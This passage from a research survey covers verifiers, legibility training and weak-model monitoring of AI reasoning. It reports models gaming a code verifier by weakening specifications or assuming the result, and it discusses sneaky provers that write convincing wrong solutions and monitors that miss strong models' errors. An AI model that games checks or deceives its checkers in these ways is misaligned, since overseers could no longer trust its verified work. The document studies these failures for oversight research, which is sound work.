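The verifier's soundness error s is the highest chance that any prover, even one that knows how the verifier works, can make it accept a wrong answer. In this task, s is 0. Amit and colleagues can't guarantee that a trained model will always find a proof, so they measure how often it does on typical problems and call this rate the model's verifiability. If the verifier accepts a fraction β of the model's answers, at least a fraction β − s of all the model's answers are right.

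They trained a very small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Imitating valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitating valid proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating valid proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

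After training by imitation alone, the model was right 98.8% of the time but could prove only 60.3% of its answers. A valid proof guaranteed that an answer was right, but a missing proof was little evidence that it was wrong, since about 97% of the unproved answers were also right. A user who discarded the unproved answers would lose many correct ones. A sound verifier can't prevent this failure of completeness.

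The most effective remedy was to let the model write out steps of the calculation first. A simple program then removed those steps and passed only the final proof to the verifier. This is much like the private scratchpad that might have reduced OpenAI's legibility tax, and here the tax was tiny, at 1.2 percentage points. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted, also worked but took more than a month on one graphics processor. The runs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each. (The reinforcement learning also began from a weaker model than the table suggests, one that could prove 40% or 48% of its answers. The paper gives both figures.)

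The guarantee is very strong, but it covers only one skill. Each new task needs its own verifier and, in this experiment, its own model. Hammond and Adam-Day chose to train their verifier because they were interested in tasks that are impractical to translate into a form that standard verification tools accept.

### Program verifiers as a reward

A program verifier, a more general tool of this kind, takes a program and a specification (a formal statement of what the program must do) and tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every possible input. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes machine-checkable verification as one of the few safeguards that can keep pace as AI models write more code than people can review.

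Take a program from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, which searches a list for an item x and returns a position i. If x isn't in the list, the program returns the list's length. The specification has three clauses:

- i is between 0 and the length of the list.
- If i is less than the length, the item at position i is x.
- No item before position i is x.

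The program is a short loop, but the verifier can't confirm that it's correct unless the author adds annotations, such as a note that at every pass through the loop, none of the items examined so far is x. The verifier checks the note and then uses it to prove the third clause. Annotations don't change what the program does. They give the verifier what it needs to check the program, much as adding 2 × 400 and 3 × 400 to the paint solution would help a reader who can't divide.

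Ma and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen models to write both the program and its annotations. The verifier itself was hard to fool, but a model could cheat by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. The researchers therefore added an audit to catch both tricks. The score for an attempt is

$$s = \Omega - 1\cdot[\text{specification altered}] - 3\cdot[\text{proof assumed}] + 2\cdot[\text{honestly verified}]$$

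where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if not, and Ω is the weighted share of the required facts that the verifier could prove. An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1, and an honest complete one between 2 and 3. Altering the specification brings the score to between −1 and 0, and assuming the result brings it to −2 or lower.

Training with partial credit raised the largest model's success rate at writing verified code from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a collection of programs written by people. Training with a reward of 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else raised it to only 71.0%, because the model learned nothing from a batch in which every attempt failed. The researchers chose the best version of each model by its score on the test problems, which inflates all these results somewhat but shouldn't account for a gap of 22 points.

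Unlike checkability training, this doesn't require retraining the verifier over repeated rounds. However, the audit is a second checker that works from a list of known ways to cheat, so someone has to notice any new ones the model finds.

### What a person still has to read

Suppose someone leaves the third clause out of the search program's specification. A program that always returns the length of the list, and so never finds anything, would then meet the specification, because the first clause allows that position and the second doesn't apply to it. The verifier would be right to accept the program even though it is useless.

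A person then has to check the specification instead of the code, and that may not be easier. The median specification in DafnyBench is 16 lines. In SWE-Proof, which Ma and colleagues based on real changes to widely used Python projects, the median is 117 lines, with four conditions that must hold before the code runs and eight that must hold after. Ma and colleagues also cite studies in which models wrote their own specifications and made them too weak.

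The SWE-Proof results show that an AI can produce a valid proof and still fail to repair the program. The proof concerns a separate model of how the project should behave, written in a form that the verifier accepts. In one test, the AI had to supply this proof and also repair the real project. After training, it fully verified up to 88.1% of the models, but its repairs passed the projects' own hidden tests in at most 72.5% of cases. In at least 15% of cases, then, it had a valid proof and a faulty repair. Training raised both figures, so learning to prove the behavior may have helped with the repairs. But in a run without a second model to help with proofs, verification improved while the repair success rate showed no clear trend.

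Mathematics has the same gap. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a system that translates English statements, such as "the sum of two even numbers is even", into Lean before proving them. A program checks that the translation is valid Lean. A translation with "product" in place of "sum" would also be valid, and true, so the system could prove the wrong theorem.

This risk is small for a famous conjecture, because the statement is short and many experts can compare it with the original. Mathematicians can therefore trust the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it, as long as they trust the checking software. *Designing a Theorem Prover*, an older guide to writing such software, recommends having a separate program check the proof when correctness is critical. It adds that even a computer-checked proof can't guarantee absolute correctness, since a proof about a program assumes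 that the computer works and usually that people use the program properly.

An unreadable proof is enough for someone who only needs to know that the claim is true, but it is less useful to a programmer who has to change the code later or wants to know whether the specification left something out. Legibility training might be more useful for the specification than for the proof. A helpful prover could write specifications that a weak checker can match to a plain description of the task, and a sneaky prover could write versions that omit a clause.

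## Harder mathematics, science and logic questions

Formal proof is an option only when someone can state the claim precisely, and most hard questions still need answers in prose. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single set of problems, which they call relatively easy, and hoped to extend the method to harder mathematics, code and matters of human preference. They also point out that some judgements are hard to justify in words. Most people recognise a friend's face at once but would struggle to explain to a stranger why it belongs to that friend. A model could mention a scar above the left eyebrow, which a checker could look for, but many people have such scars. For judgements like these, the model's track record is probably better evidence than any explanation.

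### Training without an answer key

Checkability training needs an answer key for both the verifier's labels and the prover's reward. Kirchner and colleagues think the method would work wherever each problem has a finite set of possible final answers. Multiple-choice exams meet that condition, but lucky guesses are common on them, whereas a blind guess at a GSM8K answer almost never succeeds. Suppose a prover can work out 40% of the questions on an exam with four options per question and guesses the rest. It gets 55% right, and more than a quarter of those right answers (15 out of 55) come with worthless reasoning, which the verifier would learn to accept.

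For problems with no known answer, Kirchner and colleagues suggest using other signals, such as whether a model's attempts agree. Agreement could be misleading when a model tends to repeat the same mistake. If seven of ten attempts at the problem about Shawna's father gave the wrong answer 75, that would become the label, and training would reward the helpful prover for writing convincing solutions that reach it.

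They also hope that a model trained to be legible in many subjects with known answers would stay legible in subjects without known answers. They had only one dataset, so they couldn't test this, and nobody else appears to have published such a test.

### Handing over unfinished reasoning

Researchers have at least measured how much use weak models can make of strong models' reasoning on harder problems. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Dani Roytburg, Shreya Sridhar and Daphne Ippolito collected 84,396 reasoning traces, meaning the working that a model writes before its answer. The traces came from 12 open models and covered three sets of questions:

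- 5,000 competition problems from MATH
- 448 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics from GPQA
- 1,585 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools

They left out models such as GPT-5, because the companies behind those models release only summaries of the reasoning.

The researchers took traces that ended in the right answer and cut them into prefixes, each three sentences longer than the last. They gave a weak model the question and a prefix, and let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The main weak models were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion.

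Write μ(x) for the weak models' average accuracy after seeing the first x% of a strong model's traces, and h(x) for the share of traces on which a weak model first gets the right answer at x. With n points along the trace (50 in the study), the two measures are

$$\text{First-order transfer utility} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \mu(x), \qquad \text{Second-order transfer utility} = \frac{-\sum_x h(x)\log h(x)}{\log n}$$

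First-order utility is high when a trace starts to help the weak model early. Second-order utility is high when the point at which the model first succeeds varies widely, and it excludes traces that the model never finishes correctly.

Suppose each strong model has four traces, with only four points per trace, one at each quarter, and that once the weak model gets a problem right, it also gets it right at later points.

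| Where the weak model first succeeds on the four traces | μ at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% | First-order utility | Second-order utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% | 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 75% every time | 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 25% every time | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | 0% |

A model that stated the answer in its first sentence would do very well on the first measure, and the second is meant to detect this. Second-order utility records only one point per trace, so it can't quite show whether a trace gives out its information evenly, although Roytburg and colleagues also interpret it that way. The model in the top row would get a perfect score even if each of its traces had a single decisive sentence, as long as that sentence came in a different place each time.

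### Accurate models and useful reasoning

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, averaging 81%, but came eleventh in first-order utility. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B came eighth in accuracy, with 58%, and second in utility. Across all the results, accuracy and first-order utility were negatively correlated (−0.39). Roytburg and colleagues conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but is opaque to weak ones.

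That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. It pools 36 results, one for each model on each set of questions. The models were most accurate on MATH, where their traces also helped weak models least, and this difference between subjects makes the overall correlation more negative. Calculated for each set from the paper's published results, the correlation is about −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on the LSAT. With 12 models, none of these is clearly different from zero. More accurate models therefore didn't write more useful reasoning, and there is little sign that theirs was less useful.

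Some strong models still differ widely in how well weak models do with their traces. On MATH, GPT-OSS-120B solved 96% of the problems and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 93%. The weak models averaged 35% with GPT-OSS-120B's traces and 60% with Kimi K2 Thinking's.

Longer traces tended to have higher first-order utility (a correlation of 0.68), which makes sense because half of a long trace contains more help than half of a short one. Google's Gemma 3 12B wrote the shortest traces, at 686 tokens on average, and came seventh in first-order utility. OpenReasoning-32B wrote more than eight times as much. When the researchers removed the effect of length, the new ranking still agreed well with the original on the LSAT (0.80), but only loosely on MATH (0.41) and GPQA (0.44). Length may therefore account for much of the measured utility in mathematics and science.

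The traces also tended to state the answer before they ended, so a weak model could copy it. Without the prefixes that already contained the answer, Kimi K2 Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. GPT-OSS-120B came last on both, so copying doesn't explain its poor result.

### Finishing a problem and catching an error

A checker has to notice when the reasoning is wrong, so Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models whether whole traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces were the strong models' own failures on problems that most of the models got wrong. To make the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted one subtle error into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer.

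The table shows Phi's score, which is the average of the share of correct traces it accepted and the share of incorrect traces it rejected. Guessing would give 50%.

| Questions | Score with inserted errors | Score with models' own errors | Questions Phi could solve alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 86.5% | 79.3% | 21.4% |
| LSAT | 64.6% | 83.0% | 20.3% |
| GPQA | 56.9% | 54.2% | 27.0% |

The MATH results support the assumption behind all of this work, that checking is easier than solving. Phi could solve only about a fifth of the problems, yet it judged most of the solutions correctly. On GPQA, its judgments were barely better than guessing. A checker can redo a line of algebra, but it can't tell from the text whether a chemical fact is true.

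Transfer utility predicted the monitor's success best in mathematics. When Phi flagged a MATH trace as wrong, it was more often right if the trace came from a model with high first-order utility (a correlation of about 0.9 with both kinds of error). Phi caught 81% of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes and 73% of Kimi K2 Thinking's, but only 35% of those made by GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model. Legibility training is meant to prevent this situation, where the most accurate model's mistakes are the hardest to catch.

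The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On the LSAT with inserted errors, higher utility was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. On GPQA, no positive relationship remained after the researchers controlled for length. The results also depended on the monitor. Llama scored 40% on MATH traces with inserted errors, which is worse than guessing, and it caught fewer errors in traces from models with higher utility.

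Helping a weak model finish a problem is therefore different from helping it catch a mistake. Suppose the problem is to find how much carbon-14 remains in a sample after 11,460 years. One trace begins with the correct half-life, 5,730 years. A weak model can finish from there and answer that a quarter remains, because two half-lives have passed. Another trace begins with a half-life of 2,865 years, and the weak model finishes just as easily but answers one sixteenth. If it can't recall the correct half-life, it can't tell which trace is wrong. Something like this may have happened on GPQA, where Kimi K2 Thinking's traces were among the most useful for finishing problems, but Phi caught none of Kimi's own errors.

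A trace can also have low first-order utility and still end in an answer that is easy to check. For example, a model might search for two factors of 8,051 by trying one number after another, and its trace might reach 83 × 97 only in the last line. The trace gives a weak model little help until then, so its first-order utility is low, but a single multiplication is enough to check the answer.

These results are relevant to whether models need legibility training, but they can't show whether it would work, because nobody had trained these models to be legible, no adversary had practised fooling the monitors, and no person judged the traces. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that raising a model's transfer utility might not make its errors easier to catch.

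To check whether ordinary training might already encourage useful reasoning, they also scored traces with three openly available reward models. When they compared only problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores had almost no correlation with first-order utility. A developer who trains with reward models like these shouldn't expect useful reasoning as a by-product.

### Training with a weaker partner

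*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to train a model on harder mathematics to write reasoning that a weaker model can use. Two models, both starting as copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, wrote each solution together, with a coin toss deciding which model wrote each word. The pair earned 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training adjusted only one model, the "senior", and left the "junior" unchanged.

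If the senior starts using a private shorthand, the junior will probably fail to follow, and the senior will miss the reward. The frequent switching matters because a senior that handed over only at the end of a sentence could keep control by never ending the sentence. An earlier study on GSM8K, by a group that included some of the same researchers, found that this kind of training reduced jargon without lowering accuracy.

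Jiao and colleagues tested the tandem-trained senior on competition and other advanced mathematics, including AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. Working alone, it did about as well as a model trained only for correct answers. They then had each model alternate lines with the junior and measured how often at least one of four attempts was right. The tandem-trained senior kept 99.8% of its solo score, while the correctness-only model kept 94.3%. The tandem-trained senior's wording was also slightly easier for the junior to predict.

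They also tried ordinary training that explicitly pulled the model towards the junior, similar to the penalty for drift in OpenAI's 2024 run. It didn't achieve the same combination of accuracy and compatibility, which suggests that practice with a weaker partner has a benefit that a general penalty for unusual wording lacks.

The result is encouraging about the legibility tax, because the senior showed no clear loss of accuracy on problems much harder than GSM8K's. But the correctness-only model lost only 5.7% of its score when it worked with the junior, so there was little loss for the training to prevent. The method also rewards continuing a solution rather than checking it. Jiao and colleagues accept that the pair can succeed without the junior understanding the senior's reasoning, for instance by one model correcting the other's mistakes. Their training has no sneaky role, so the junior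 never has to reject a convincing wrong solution.

No published work appears to apply any version of checkability training, with its helpful and sneaky provers, to science questions, logic questions or harder mathematics. No one appears to have tested whether people can check legibility-trained solutions to problems harder than GSM8K's, either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) still cites the 2024 study as evidence that the training helps human checkers.

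### Solutions with errors that experts have marked

A human test on harder problems would need long solutions, some right and some wrong, in which experts have already located the errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five such datasets. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and Python programming, and the fifth combines law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on formal logic.

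The errors in the medical set are mistakes that language models made on exam questions chosen to make them fail. Experts wrote the flawed science solutions, and a model generated the flawed mathematics solutions. The programming set contains arguments for and against proposed programs, with experts' notes on the arguments' flaws. For law, surgery and Lojban, experts marked individual sentences.

Recchia and colleagues asked eight models to decide whether a solution (or a sentence) was correct or flawed, and to say what was wrong with the flawed ones. The table gives the best model's result on each task. The first column is an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of correct items the model recognised with the share of its "correct" judgements that were right.

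| Material | Telling correct from flawed, best model (F1) | Naming the error, best model | Naming the error, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | Not tested |
| University-level mathematics | 0.87 | 87% | Not tested |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Python arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | Not applicable | 40% | 26% |
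| Law | 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The newest model tested was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. There appear to be no published scores for the leading models of late 2026, which would probably do considerably better.

The human figure for medicine comes from a single clinician, whereas several clinicians had decided what the errors were, and a group might have done much better. But a real user is also likely to be working alone. If a trained clinician can name only a third of the errors in a model's medical reasoning, more legible solutions could help a lot.

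Recchia and colleagues had no human comparison for science and mathematics. Instead, they gave OpenAI's o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one and asked it to describe the first error. Its descriptions matched those of the solution writers 79% of the time in science and 91% in mathematics. That is only somewhat better than the best models did without the correct solution, so some of the remaining disagreement may be about where an error begins.

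Recognizing that a solution is wrong and identifying the error are separate skills. On the science set, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. OpenAI's verifiers produce only a score, so a verifier could rank solutions well from signs of a wrong answer without finding the mistake. It might then fail on a subject where those signs are different.

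Scores were lowest for arguments that reach the right verdict about a program for faulty reasons. Both models and people tended to miss the flaw when they agreed with the conclusion. This matters for legibility training because OpenAI's verifiers are not trained to reject such arguments. These arguments would be much more common outside grade-school arithmetic, as the multiple-choice exam example shows.

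Recchia and colleagues suggest using the datasets to test how well a verifier from a prover-verifier game performs on difficult problems in other subjects. Nobody appears to have done this with a verifier from checkability training. A good result would still leave some doubt, since the errors in the datasets may differ from those of a model that has learned to deceive.

How hard an error is to find also depends on which model wrote it. *FLAWS* (2025) had language models insert errors into papers from ICML, a machine-learning conference, and tested whether other models could find them. GPT-5's errors were generally harder to find than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A sneaky prover's errors could well be harder still, because it trains against the checkers and neither of these models did.
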